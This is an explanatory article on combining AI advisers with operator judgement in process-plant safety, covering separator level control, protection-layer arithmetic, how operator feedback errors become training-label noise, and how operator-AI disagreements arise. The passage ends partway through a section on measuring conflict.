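# Risks of combining AI advice with operator judgement in industrial safety

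## How operators and AI share safety decisions in a plant

Intelligence augmentation (IA) is the use of AI to support decisions in which humans still take part. In the process industries (chemicals, oil and gas, power), this usually means that software, called the AI adviser, reads plant data and recommends a diagnosis or an action to the operator in the control room. Under full automation, the software acts without needing anyone's agreement.

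The Process Safety Report's *Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety* (2026) lists operator support among the areas where energy and process companies are speeding up their adoption of AI. Selvam, Raja and colleagues write in *Process safety in the era of AI* that AI can give earlier signs of a leak, ease floods of alarms and improve the diagnosis of incidents. The hazards are fires, explosions and toxic releases, so a wrong decision can kill people. Keeping a person involved in the decision guards against some of the software's mistakes but also introduces mistakes of another kind.

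### The control room and its safeguards

A control room operator monitors a plant's temperatures, pressures, flows and levels and intervenes when they become abnormal. Under fully manual control, as the firm PSRG describes it, the operator also makes every adjustment by hand. Most plants leave routine adjustments to a control system. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the control system keeps the process on target while the operator stands by and intervenes when the system fails. To intervene well, the operator needs situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

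A basic process control system runs the plant's everyday operations. *Basic Process Control System*, a definition from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), says it takes signals from the process, the equipment or the operator and sends out signals that keep the plant running as desired. The definition excludes serious safety duties, which separate equipment performs. The smallest unit of control is a loop, in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the reading with a target (the setpoint), and a valve moves in response.

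An alarm draws the operator's attention to a reading that has passed a limit. It protects the plant only if the operator has time to notice it, work out the cause and act. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an EEMUA benchmark of no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The steady rate comes to 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift, but investigators at the oil company Esso once counted 8,500 in one such shift.

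A safety instrumented system backs up the operator. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines it as a separate and independent combination of sensors, logic solvers (the devices that apply the shutdown rule), final elements such as valves, and support systems. It takes the process to a safe state when the process violates predetermined conditions, and no operator has to approve the shutdown. Engineers call each independent safeguard a protection layer, whether it is an automatic trip or an alarm with operator response. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, points to BS EN 61511 as the standard for safety instrumented systems and BS EN 62682 as the standard for alarm management.

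### An oil and gas separator

A two-phase separator is a vessel that splits a stream of crude oil and gas. The gas collects at the top, the oil at the bottom, and each leaves by its own outlet. The oil level has to stay between two limits. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Processing systems/design* explains that liquid carries over into the gas line above the upper limit, and gas blows out through the liquid outlet below the lower one. Engineers set the normal level, the alarm levels and the shutdown levels inside that range.

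The damage from both failures occurs downstream. In gas blowby, according to PetroWiki, gas rushes into the next separator until the pressures equalise, possibly above what the second vessel can withstand. Liquid carry-over can wreck downstream equipment, and Processing Magazine's *Overpressure protection against liquid overfill* gives the overfilled drum ahead of a compressor as a classic example.

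Wen (2023), in *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, a doctoral thesis, simulates a small separator of this kind. The vessel is 1 m high with a cross-section of 1 m², and the setpoint is 0.50 m of oil. Two instruments measure the level. The operator reads a tubular gauge, while a differential pressure transmitter feeds the automatic controller. Controller and operator can both move the same valve. The level obeys

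$$C\,\frac{dh}{dt} = b\,u - a\sqrt{h}$$

where $h$ is the height of the oil, $C$ the cross-section of the vessel, $u$ the valve opening, and $a$ and $b$ constants for the flow out and the flow in. The level settles where the two flows balance, at $b\,u = a\sqrt{h}$, so it varies with the square of the valve opening. An opening of 50% holds the oil at 0.50 m. At 45% the level settles at about 0.40 m, and anything held above roughly 71% overflows the vessel in the end. Wen takes 0.50 m plus or minus 0.03 m as normal fluctuation.

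Wen models the oil vessel as a textbook water tank and assumes that crude has the density of water. The stated maximum inflow of 1 m³ per second would fill the empty vessel in one second. The valve is also on the inflow, so opening it raises the level. In Kenexis' *HAZOP Worksheets* (2014), a consultancy's sample hazard study, the level control valve is on the liquid side, and opening it too far drains the vessel. Wen's model still works as an illustration, but its numbers do not describe a real oilfield vessel.

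The Kenexis sample is better on safeguards. It lists two against a high level: the operator's response to an alarm from transmitter LT-101A, and a shutdown on a second transmitter, LT-101B, that closes the inlet valve. Judging by the tags, the alarm shares its transmitter with the control loop, LIC-101A, and the shutdown has its own. If LT-101A drifted, both the control loop and the alarm would go wrong.

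Shared faults of this sort matter because of how engineers add up their protection. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA) they multiply the frequency of the event that starts the trouble by each layer's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the layer does not work when the plant needs it. Wen assigns these values to a separator at risk of overpressure:

| Protection layer | Probability of failure on demand |
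|---|---|
| Basic process control system | 1 in 100 |
| Operator response to alarm | 1 in 10 |
| Safety instrumented system | 1 in 100 |
| Manual shutdown | 1 in 100 |

If the starting deviation is always present, the product is one accident in ten million. The multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently. If there is dependence, meaning that one component's failure makes another's more likely, the true risk is higher. Wen also ran the case through a Bayesian network, which can represent dependence, and got an accident probability between 7.6 in a million and 1.1 in ten thousand, or 76 to 1,100 times the LOPA figure. The whole gap cannot be attributed to dependence, because the network also used different failure data, some of it expert judgement. Wen regards such ranges as fit only for comparison.

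An AI adviser added to the separator reads the plant data and recommends a valve opening, say 45% instead of 50%, and the operator decides whether to set it. If the adviser helps the operator find the cause of an alarm sooner, it should improve the weakest number in the table, the operator's 1 in 10. But an adviser that reads the same transmitter as the control loop adds no independent layer of protection.

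### Why augmentation and not AI alone

*Process safety 4.0* (Arunthavanathan, Sajid and colleagues, 2024), an article in the AIChE Journal, argues that AI should augment operators and collaborate with them, despite a growing belief that it may eventually replace people, because running a process plant without human involvement raises safety concerns. AIChE's (2024) summary of the article links this position to weaknesses in AI: its workings are opaque, it adapts poorly, and disturbances can disrupt it. AI also relies on historical data, so it needs training on similar incidents before it can detect a new one.

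That last weakness bites hard in this field, because serious accidents are rare and no two plants are quite alike. Ziani, Hassall and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence in process safety and risk management*, a 2026 book chapter, point to the same shortage of large historical datasets and want AI as an addition to expert judgement. (The chapter also credits AI monitoring with a 30% cut in the rate of events. It gives no plants and no comparison alongside the figure, which therefore carries little weight.)

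AI alone has gaps, but an operator does not necessarily fill them. An opaque recommendation is opaque to the operator too, and the operator may never have lived through the rare accident either. But the operator does have other evidence. Wen contrasts the machine's precise readings of a fixed set of things with the human's rougher view of many, and the machine's programmed logic with the human's experience and flexibility. Wen counts ordinary automatic control as AI, so the contrast fits an AI adviser that learns only loosely. It still shows what a person can contribute at the separator, where someone who suspects the transmitter can go and read the gauge.

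An earlier analysis of the same pressure case counted only automatic equipment and implies a failure probability of 8.15 in ten thousand over a year. When Wen includes human action, even the pessimistic figure of 1.1 in ten thousand is about seven times lower. This supports keeping people involved, but the comparison overstates the operator's benefit. Wen assumes that the human steps in after the automation has failed, and so can rescue a failing system but hardly ever disrupt a working one. With augmentation, the operator can also make a working system fail.

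Arunthavanathan and colleagues do not overlook this. According to Texas A&M University's *Engineers Explore Intelligence Augmentation To Improve Safety*, an account from the university where several of the researchers work, they identify risks on both sides. For AI the risks are poor data, too much reliance on the system, a weak grasp of context, misinterpretation of the model, and difficulties in training and adaptation. For augmentation they are

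- human error in the feedback that people give the AI,
- conflict between the AI's decision and the human's,
- biased judgement,
- complexity in implementation,
- doubtful reliability.

The last two overlap in practice, since both concern what it takes to install and maintain the combined system. Counting them as one leaves four risks to examine.

The lists of AI risks and augmentation risks also overlap. Overreliance is listed as a risk of AI, but it is something people do. Wrong feedback is a source of poor data. A plant that chooses augmentation therefore keeps many of the AI risks and adds the augmentation risks, on the assumption that the operator removes more error than they add. Faisal Khan, one of the researchers, expects augmentation to reduce incident rates and operating costs and to raise reliability. Texas A&M University reports this as an expectation and gives no plant results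 to support it.

One argument for full automation is that it would leave no room for conflict between human and AI, as Wen (2023) observes in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*. In a thesis, Wen calls full automation the ultimate way to eliminate that risk, but expects people and automated systems to work together for a long time. Khan supervised the thesis, and Khan's co-authors Amin and Pistikopoulos collaborated on the research. The case for augmentation and some of the sharpest warnings about it therefore come from one circle of researchers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

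Plants already fully automate one kind of safety decision. A safety instrumented system trips without operator approval because engineers defined the condition and the response in advance. The dispute is over automating decisions that engineers can't define in advance, such as whether a rising level reading means too much oil or a dirty sensor. Removing the operator from those decisions would end conflicts between the operator and the AI, but it would not correct the AI's blind spots.

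### The decision loop

Wen grades collaboration from manual control (level 0) to mutual collaboration (level 3), where the automation can perform every task and interact correctly with people. According to Wen, industry in 2023 was at level 1, where automation is programmed and a human can intervene at any time. It was moving towards level 2, where the automation learns from changes around it and the human intervenes only for safety. An AI adviser fits this scale badly because it may learn a great deal without operating any equipment. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes an arrangement closer to augmentation, in which the AI supports the operator's decision in near real time and learns from human feedback, but only the operator carries out the action. Engineers call a system human-in-the-loop when a person must judge, approve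 or correct the AI's output. The loop at the separator has six steps.

1. The sensors report. The transmitter sends a level reading to the control system and the adviser, and the operator can read the gauge. Conflict can begin here, if the two instruments disagree.

2. The AI recommends. The adviser turns the readings into a diagnosis and a valve setting. Mistakes at this step are the AI's own, though some may go back to what people taught it earlier.

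3. The operator judges the advice, and accepts, changes or rejects it. Biased judgement enters here. An operator may follow the adviser despite contrary evidence (automation bias) or turn down advice that is better than the operator's own judgement (algorithm aversion). Conflict can also start at this step with identical readings, when operator and AI interpret them differently.

4. Someone acts. If only the operator can move the valve, a disagreement ends with the operator's choice. In Wen's separator the controller can move it too, and the two can work the same valve in opposite directions.

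5. The plant's records take in the outcome: the readings, the advice, the operator's response and what the level did next. Feedback error enters here. It is a wrong correction, label or approval by a person that the AI later learns from.

6. The record retrains the AI. Whatever went wrong at the fifth step now shapes future advice. An adviser that never retrains escapes this, at the price of never learning from its operators either.

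Problems with complexity and reliability can arise at any link in the loop, because each one has to be installed and maintained. Wen notes that automated control relies heavily on IT support, which may not arrive in time, and that operators can do little to correct a faulty program on site. Rules on human oversight add further work.

A single small fault can affect most of the loop. Suppose the oil stands at 0.50 m, but the transmitter has drifted and shows 0.60 m. The adviser recommends closing the valve to 45%. The operator, busy with other alarms, accepts without checking the gauge. According to Wen's equation, the oil settles at about 0.40 m, well below the normal band, while the transmitter shows an acceptable 0.50 m. No alarm that depends on that transmitter will sound. The record now contains a high reading, a recommendation, an approval and a return to the setpoint, so the adviser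 retrains on it as a success.

A more careful operator would have read the gauge and rejected the AI's advice. The record would then show an operator overriding advice that looked right given all the data the AI had. Unless someone also recorded the gauge reading, the data would not show that the operator was right.

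## How operators' mistakes are learned by the AI

When engineers retrain an AI adviser on plant records, the operators' responses become the labels it learns from. A label is the answer attached to one example, such as "real" or "false" for an alarm. An operator's mistake can therefore affect the plant when it is made and then affect every later recommendation in similar conditions.

Researchers use the term "label noise" for the share and pattern of wrong labels in the training data. Despite the name, only some of these errors are random and average out. A small number of systematic errors can do more damage than a large number of random ones.

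### The forms that feedback takes

The most direct form of feedback is a yes or no. When the AI adviser at the separator warns that the oil is rising towards its upper limit, the operator marks the alarm as real or false, often before anyone knows the cause. An alarm that clears by itself looks false, even if it was caused by a valve that stuck for a minute and then came free. A rushed operator may also press the wrong button.

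Correcting a diagnosis takes more knowledge. An operator who changes the adviser's diagnosis from a blocked outlet to a faulty transmitter may be right, or may have picked the most familiar fault on the list. Even specialists find it hard to identify the fault afterwards. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes a system for repairing machines in data centres, where experts review the records to work out which component failed. If technicians reseated several components at once and the machine recovered, it is hard to tell which one was at fault. The same problem arises when a plant crew cleans a transmitter and frees a valve on the same visit.

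An AI adviser can tell little from an override about the operator's reasons. For example, the adviser recommends a valve opening of 45% and the operator sets 48%. The recommendation may have been wrong, or the operator may have been protecting the next vessel or known that a maintenance crew was about to start work. If the training data present 48% as the right answer, the adviser may learn a setting that depended on circumstances it has no data about.

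Silence is the most ambiguous response an AI can learn from. An operator who does not respond may agree, may not have seen the advice, or may be busy elsewhere. If designers count silence as approval, the AI learns from inattention as if it were agreement. Active approval has a similar weakness. *FlowExtract* (2026), a paper on converting maintenance flowcharts into digital form, cites research showing that people who check automatic output find a wrong item harder to detect than a missing one. It therefore recommends that the software leave out doubtful items and let the expert add them. This suits documents because the expert can compare the output with the original. If an AI adviser left out doubtful events, the operator would have to find them unaided, and any the operator missed would be recorded as normal operation.

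### Slips and systematic errors

Slips are random, so an operator who presses the wrong button is as likely to do so on a real alarm as on a false one, and on any piece of equipment. Systematic errors tend in one direction. For example, an operator who has seen the same level alarm clear by itself forty times will probably mark the forty-first false without looking. This habit is hard to avoid in a control room with thousands of alarms a shift, and it is hard to argue anyone out of it because the alarm usually is false.

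Systematic errors can come from operators' training, from habits that pass between shifts, or from automation bias towards the AI adviser. More data reduces the effect of occasional slips, because a model averages over many examples, but it only makes the model more confident in a habit that operators share.

### The arithmetic of wrong labels

Let $p$ be the true probability that an event with certain readings is real. Operators label a share $r_1$ of real events false, and a share $r_0$ of false events real. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the probability that a model learns from such labels. An event can get the label "real" in two ways: it is real and the operator recognises it, or it is false and the operator gets it wrong. Adding the two gives

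$$\tilde{p} = (1-r_1)\,p + r_0\,(1-p) = r_0 + (1 - r_0 - r_1)\,p$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the learned probability. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) describes the result as a scaled and shifted copy of the original. It never falls below $r_0$ or rises above $1 - r_1$, so safe and dangerous events look more alike than they are. The formula assumes that the model reproduces the labels' probabilities perfectly, and that the two error rates depend only on whether the event is real.

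Suppose operators accept 2% of false alarms as real ($r_0$) and dismiss 30% of real events ($r_1$). The engineers want a warning whenever the probability $p$ that an event is real is at least 0.50. For an event at $p$ = 0.50, the model has learned a probability of 0.02 + 0.68 × 0.50 = 0.36, so it gives no warning. The learned probability reaches 0.50 only when the true one is (0.50 − 0.02) / 0.68, or about 0.71, so events between 0.50 and 0.71 pass without a warning. If operators dismissed more than half of all real events, the learned probability would never reach 0.50 and the adviser would never warn, even about an event that was certain to be real.

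If the slip rate is instead 10% in each direction, the formula becomes 0.10 + 0.80$p$, and a true probability of 0.50 stays at 0.50. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* shows that this holds for any equal rates, as long as labels are right more often than wrong. But a plant may well want a warning at a lower probability, since a missed release does more harm than a needless check. With a warning point of 0.20, the same slips make the adviser start warning at a true probability of 0.125. Operators then get more nuisance alarms, which gives them more reason to dismiss the warnings.

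The problem is worse when real events are rare. Suppose a plant records 10,000 events, of which 100 are real, and the operators label them with error rates $r_0$ = 2% and $r_1$ = 10%.

| | Label "real" | Label "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| False events | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Nearly 98% of the labels are right, but only 90 of the 288 "real" labels (31%) are. The adviser therefore trains on more than two false examples of a real event for each true one. Most of the wrong labels come from the smaller error rate, because it applies to 99 times as many events.

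As long as $r_0$ and $r_1$ add up to less than 1, the formula is a rising straight line, so the model still ranks events in the right order of probability. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the theory to gamma-ray astronomy, identifies choosing the threshold as the only difficulty. In the first example, engineers who knew both error rates could lower the warning threshold from 0.50 to 0.36 and get back exactly the warnings they wanted.

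Correcting for operators' errors with a single threshold requires knowing the error rates, and the rates must be the same for every kind of alarm, which is probably not true in a control room. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives the general version of the formula, in which both error rates can vary with the readings. Suppose operators distrust a pump alarm and dismiss 60% of its real events, but dismiss only 10% of a vessel alarm's real events, and accept 2% of false alarms as real ($r_0$) in both cases. A pump event with a true probability of 0.80 then gets a learned probability of 0.32, while a vessel event with a true probability of 0.40 gets 0.37. The AI adviser ranks the vessel event first, although the pump event is twice as likely to be real, and no single threshold can correct the ranking.

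Some uneven patterns of mistakes are less harmful. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* also considers mistakes that are equally likely in both directions and become rarer the further an event lies from the borderline. An operator who hesitates only over ambiguous alarms would make such mistakes. The warning point of 0.50 then remains correct, provided that the operator is right more than half the time even on the ambiguous alarms.

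### Evidence from industry

All the rates above are assumed. The literature seems to contain no measured error rates for control room feedback. It also seems to contain no study from 2025 or 2026 that trained a fault-diagnosis model on real operators' feedback with the mistakes left in, although some recent work comes close.

In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) studied a camera system that inspects factory products. The detector stores features from small patches of pictures of good products, and flags a new picture if any patch differs too much from the stored ones. When an inspector rules that a flagged product is normal, the system immediately adds patches from its picture to the store. Starting from ten good samples, these corrections closed a median 66% of the gap to a detector built on the full training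 set. They improved detection in 12 of 15 product categories and worsened it in none. But the inspector was simulated and always gave the correct answer. Abbas and colleagues leave trials with live experts to future work, and expect wrong labels to do the most harm when the store is small.

If an inspector passed a cracked part as normal, the system would probably add patches of the crack to its store and then treat similar cracks as familiar. The recommended version has a filter that admits only patches unlike those already stored. This keeps out duplicates, but it would let the crack in, since the crack is the unusual part of the picture. Nearly all the detector's learning came from rulings that an alarm was false, while corrections of missed defects had almost no effect. In a plant, a system built this way would learn readily from operators who dismiss alarms but hardly at all from those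 who report a problem it missed.

Feedback can also mislead an AI adviser without any retraining. A language model placed above other diagnostic tools can change its diagnosis after reading a technician's note. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave language models evidence about faults in bearings, semiconductor equipment and a simulated chemical plant, then added one sentence giving an outside diagnosis. Kim also repeated each question with nothing added, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Across five datasets, a conflicting diagnosis overturned some correct judgements.

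The chemical plant test used seven language models and 150 simulated runs. The outside diagnoses came from a statistical model, not a person. The language models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 15 of 99 cases and failed to adopt a correct diagnosis in 140 of 295. If they handle operators' notes the same way, they will fail to use correct feedback more often than they are misled by wrong feedback.

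### When correcting takes effort

Operators correct an AI adviser while doing other work, so the effort a correction takes should affect how often they make one. The best evidence comes from far outside the process industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

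The original study, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), recruited these people online to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly suggested by an AI, and was asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Half the participants only had to say whether the figure was right, while the others also had to enter the correct value if they rejected it. The results cover the last seven tables, four with wrong suggestions and three with right ones.

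People who had to supply the right value accepted more wrong suggestions, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who did not, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for personal characteristics and time spent. Bengio and colleagues report the missed errors but not the unchanged accuracy, which makes the finding sound worse than it was.

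The kinds of mistake in the labels matter more than the total number. When correcting the adviser took more effort, operators made fewer mistakes of one kind but more of another, a change that a single accuracy figure hides. If the adviser's most dangerous mistake is to call a real event false, a laborious correction form will let more of those mistakes into the training data, even though the average quality of the labels stays the same.

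The kind of error affected detection much more than effort did. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. An operator might likewise notice an impossible temperature and approve a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Operators know their plant far better than online workers know emissions accounting, so the percentages will not carry over, though the same types of error might still be the hardest to catch.

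Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. In a control room, the operator could reject the advice with one press, and an engineer could work out the right diagnosis after the shift.

### Retraining on people who follow the AI

So far we have assumed that operators' error rates are fixed. They can change when the AI is repeatedly retrained, because the people who label the next set of training data have seen the AI's recommendations.

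Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, set out a theory of this loop. Let $U_t$ be the quality of the current model's recommendations, measured against the truth. People who use them make decisions of quality $U_t + \delta$, where $\delta$ is what they add or take away. The company then trains the next model to reproduce those decisions. If it succeeds completely,

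$$U_{t+1} = U_t + \delta(U_t)$$

Each model is better than the last as long as people improve on the advice, and worse if they degrade it. Quality can settle at a point where people no longer change it in either direction ($\delta = 0$), and that point may be well below the best achievable quality. The company cannot tell whether quality is rising or falling, because it tests each model against the human decisions, and the model matches them equally well in both cases.

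Sühr and colleagues tested part of this with 1,408 people and kept 1,289 for the analysis. Participants solved a packing puzzle in which they had three minutes to choose among 18 items to get the highest value without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, so the researchers could score each answer against it. Participants who worked alone reached 90.9% of the best possible value. Others got recommendations from one of six models, whose own quality ranged from 72% to 92%. People reached 89.4% with the weakest model and 92.6% with the strongest. They therefore improved on the weakest model by about 17.5 percentage points, but on the strongest by only half a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the loop would settle at around 92%.

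This is encouraging, since even a poor first model would recover, but the researchers did not run the loop. They trained all six models on perfect solutions and inferred the path from separate groups of people. The participants were also good at the puzzle without help, and the screen showed them the values of their own solution and the recommended one side by side, though some still submitted the worse one. A plant operator gets no such score and may be worse than the adviser at recognising a rare fault, so $\delta$ could well be negative in a plant.

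*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested how bias passes from people to an AI and back. Fifty people saw arrays of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sad, but the participants called 53% of them sad. An image-recognition model trained on their 5,000 answers called 65% of new arrays sad. A new group of fifty then judged each array before seeing the model's judgement. They showed no bias at first, calling 49.9% of arrays sad, but by the last block of trials they called 61% sad. The bias did not grow when participants saw other people's judgements instead of the model's.

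Why did the model exaggerate a lean of three points? Glickman and Sharot retrained it on different sets of labels to find out.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Lean towards "sad" in the labels | Lean in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| True answers, slightly tilted | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
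| Random answers, slightly tilted | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The same small bias did little harm when the labels were accurate but determined every answer when they were random. The label noise formula gives the same result. If people answer at random but say "sad" 53% of the time, then $r_0$ is 0.53 and $r_1$ is 0.47. The term with $p$ drops out, so the learned probability of "sad" is 0.53 for every picture. Because this is above one half, the model always answers "sad".

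Slips are therefore more harmful than they looked earlier. Slips that are equally likely in both directions do not move a warning point of 0.50, but they bring all the learned probabilities closer to it, so even a slight habit of favouring one label can move some of them across. Most alarms in a plant are false, and operators tend to label them that way. Careless labelling combined with that habit makes the adviser less likely to warn.

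Judging faces for half a second is very different from running a separator. An accurate model also had the opposite effect in another of the experiments, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with the model reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The loop can therefore spread good judgement as well as bad, depending on the quality of the labels that go into it.

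### Checks on training labels

The obvious check is to ask more than one person. Suppose three operators label each of the 10,000 events in the earlier example and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, $r_0$ falls from 2% to about 0.1% and $r_1$ from 10% to 2.8%. The majority then labels 109 events "real", 97 of them correctly, compared with 90 of 288 for one operator. If all three operators make the same mistakes, the result is still 90 of 288. Independence matters here for the same reason it does with protection layers. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between labellers overstates quality when they have all seen the same AI suggestion. The extra labellers should therefore see the readings but not the adviser's diagnosis or each other's answers.

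No control room can spare three operators for every alarm, but an engineer could review all 288 alarms labelled "real" and correct most of the 198 wrong labels among them. The ten real events that operators dismissed are far harder to find among the 9,712 alarms labelled "false". A random sample of 100 of those alarms has about a one in ten chance of including any of the ten. Reviewers would do better to check alarms that operators dismissed shortly before a trip, a repair or a second alarm.

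Those later events are a check. Sühr and colleagues, writing about medicine, advise companies to have outside experts confirm diagnoses or to follow up with patients to see whether the diagnoses were correct. The equivalent at the separator would be a gauge reading or a maintenance report of a stuck valve. But when an operator responds well to a real alarm, no accident follows, so the record looks the same as it does after a false alarm. The check also has to come from a separate instrument. In the earlier case, the drifted transmitter's reading returned to the setpoint while the actual level fell too low.

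*HardwareDx* trains its model without fault labels. The model learns from sequences of repair actions and whether the machine recovered, so it predicts what to do without identifying the cause. This is attractive for data centres, where a failed repair usually means another attempt. In a plant, however, shutting down clears almost any alarm, so an adviser trained only on recovery could learn to recommend shutdowns far too often.

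Sühr and colleagues say companies should at least train the AI only on cases where they are confident of the decision. This makes the labels more reliable but skews the training data, because plants tend to investigate events that caused damage or lost production, and rarely the near misses from which the AI could learn to warn early.

Real events are too rare for engineers to weight labels well by the reliability of the operator who gave them. Five operators who share the 100 real events see 20 each. One who misses 10% of them gets two wrong and one who misses 20% gets four wrong, a difference that could easily be luck. Engineers could instead score operators by how often they agree with colleagues, but then an operator who walks to the gauge and finds the transmitter wrong would disagree with the others and look the least reliable.

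Another approach keeps the bad labels and changes the training method. A loss function is the penalty that a model tries to minimise during training. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves that with a suitable loss function, a model can still find the best rule for clean data even if operators mislabel real and false events at different rates. When the rates vary from one event to the next, its results require that some rule could separate real from false events without error, which is a demanding assumption for ambiguous alarms. The loss function also has to suit the pattern of mistakes. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) points out that a loss function that tolerates equal error rates in both directions can fail when the two rates differ. A team that assumes its operators err equally in both directions may get little protection if they mostly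 err by dismissing real alarms.

Finding individual wrong labels usually takes more data than a plant has. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (2025) describes the same problem in software testing, where people label a program's results as correct or faulty. Methods in that field had assumed that people always label correctly, although wrong labels harm the training. The paper proposes a way to detect wrong labels without a large set of tests. It is not known whether this would work on plant alarms.

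All these remedies need a test that does not reward copying operators' mistakes. Suppose engineers tested a perfect model against the operators' labels in the 10,000-event example. It would flag the 100 real events and be marked as missing 198 of the 288 that operators had flagged. A model that repeated every operator mistake would get full marks. Engineers therefore need a protected test set of cases with carefully verified labels that nobody uses for training. Abbas and colleagues found that testing on pictures which inspectors had already corrected pushed scores towards perfection, because the detector had memorised them. *HardwareDx* keeps a "golden set" of recent repairs, filtered by experts and chosen to represent the most common faults. A plant would have to add rare and dangerous faults, taken from incident investigations or simulation.

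With such a test in place, engineers can stop the adviser from learning live. Corrections wait in a queue until someone reviews them, and the retrained version has to pass the test before it goes into the control room, where it may also need approval as a change to the plant. Abbas and colleagues say that correcting a model in regulated manufacturing can take weeks to months. During that time operators keep seeing a mistake they have already reported, which may discourage them from reporting the next one. For safety decisions the delay is probably worth it, because live learning would let a single wrong press change the advice for the following shift. If the adviser is a language model that reads operators' notes, freezing its training is not enough, and someone needs to review the notes as well.

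## How disagreement between operator and AI arises and is measured

When an operator and an AI adviser disagree about whether to move a valve, someone has to decide straight away, although engineers can leave the operator's correction for weeks before the AI learns from it. Wen, Amin and colleagues (2022) treated such disagreements as a hazard in their own right in *A methodology to assess human-automated system conflict from safety perspective*. They argued that most automated systems have two decision-makers, a human and a machine, and that a contradiction between them can turn a fault into an accident.

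### Kinds of conflict and their causes

In this theory, a human-AI conflict is a difference between the operator and the AI in what they observe, how they interpret it, or what they do. At the separator, an observation conflict occurs when the operator's gauge shows 57% and the transmitter that feeds the AI shows 50%. In an interpretation conflict, both instruments might show 57%, but the AI diagnoses a blocked outlet while the operator expects a surge to pass. In an action conflict, the controller opens the valve and the operator closes it.

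Some computer scientists define conflict more narrowly, requiring that the parties have contradictory goals, know that they do, and be forced to choose. Wen drops these conditions, which makes sense for a plant, because the operator and the controller at the separator both work towards a level of 50% and can still give the valve conflicting commands.

Interpretation conflict is the hardest kind to define precisely. Wen's definition includes confusion, surprise and doubt about what the automation is doing, as well as the conviction that it is wrong. Pilots call this automation surprise. Drivers experience it when a car brakes for no visible reason, which had happened to over 70% of respondents in a survey that Wen cites. The definition is broad enough to include an operator who hesitates before accepting correct advice.

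In *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, Wen describes three ways a conflict between operator and AI can arise. Typically, a difference in observation leads to a difference in interpretation and then in action. A conflict can also begin with interpretation, when both parties have the same readings. Or it can begin with an action, as when an operator enters a wrong setting during start-up. In all three cases, the action changes the oil level, so the conflict affects the next set of readings and can start another round.

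Wen names four common causes: sensor faults, human error, sabotage and cyberattack. Each party's reading is the normal value plus whatever has corrupted it:

$$x_A = x_N + f_S + f_C \qquad\qquad x_H = x_N + f_H + f_I$$

Here $x_A$ is the AI's reading, $x_H$ the operator's, and $x_N$ the normal value. The added terms are the errors from sensor faults ($f_S$), cyberattack ($f_C$), human error ($f_H$) and sabotage ($f_I$). Subtracting one reading from the other removes the normal value:

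$$x_A - x_H = f_S + f_C - f_H - f_I$$

The gap therefore consists entirely of errors, but it does not show which reading is wrong. If the AI reports 50% and the operator 57%, the transmitter may be seven points low, the operator may have read the gauge seven points too high, or each may be partly wrong. If both readings are seven points too high, the errors cancel and the gap is zero.

### From a fault to risky operation

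Wen sets out six scenarios for what can happen at a plant with a human and an automatic controller.

1. The sensor's reading stays within the normal range, and the plant keeps running.
2. The sensor detects a fault and an alarm sounds, but the operator cannot confirm it. This is an observation conflict. The operator intervenes, perhaps by flushing the transmitter, the fault disappears, and the plant keeps running.
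3. The fault remains after the operator intervenes. Operator and controller agree on a correction, it works, and the plant keeps running.
4. They disagree on the correction, which is an action conflict. The operator resolves it, the correction works, and the plant keeps running.
5. Someone makes the correction but it does not have the desired result. The plant is now in what Wen calls risky operation.
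6. The action conflict stays unresolved, and the plant goes into risky operation with no agreed correction at all.

The sequence shows how the effects of a minor fault can grow. A dirty transmitter does no harm in the second scenario, but in the sixth it has led two parties to adjust the same valve in opposite directions.

It also misses faults that the sensor doesn't detect, because every scenario after the first begins with the sensor detecting a fault. A transmitter stuck at 50% shows a normal level however much oil is in the vessel, so the plant stays in the first scenario even if the operator can see from the gauge that the vessel is filling up.

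### Where a difference becomes a conflict

The theory has one variable for each kind of conflict between the AI and the operator: $d_x$ for observations, $d_y$ for interpretations and $d_u$ for actions. Each variable is the AI's value minus the operator's.

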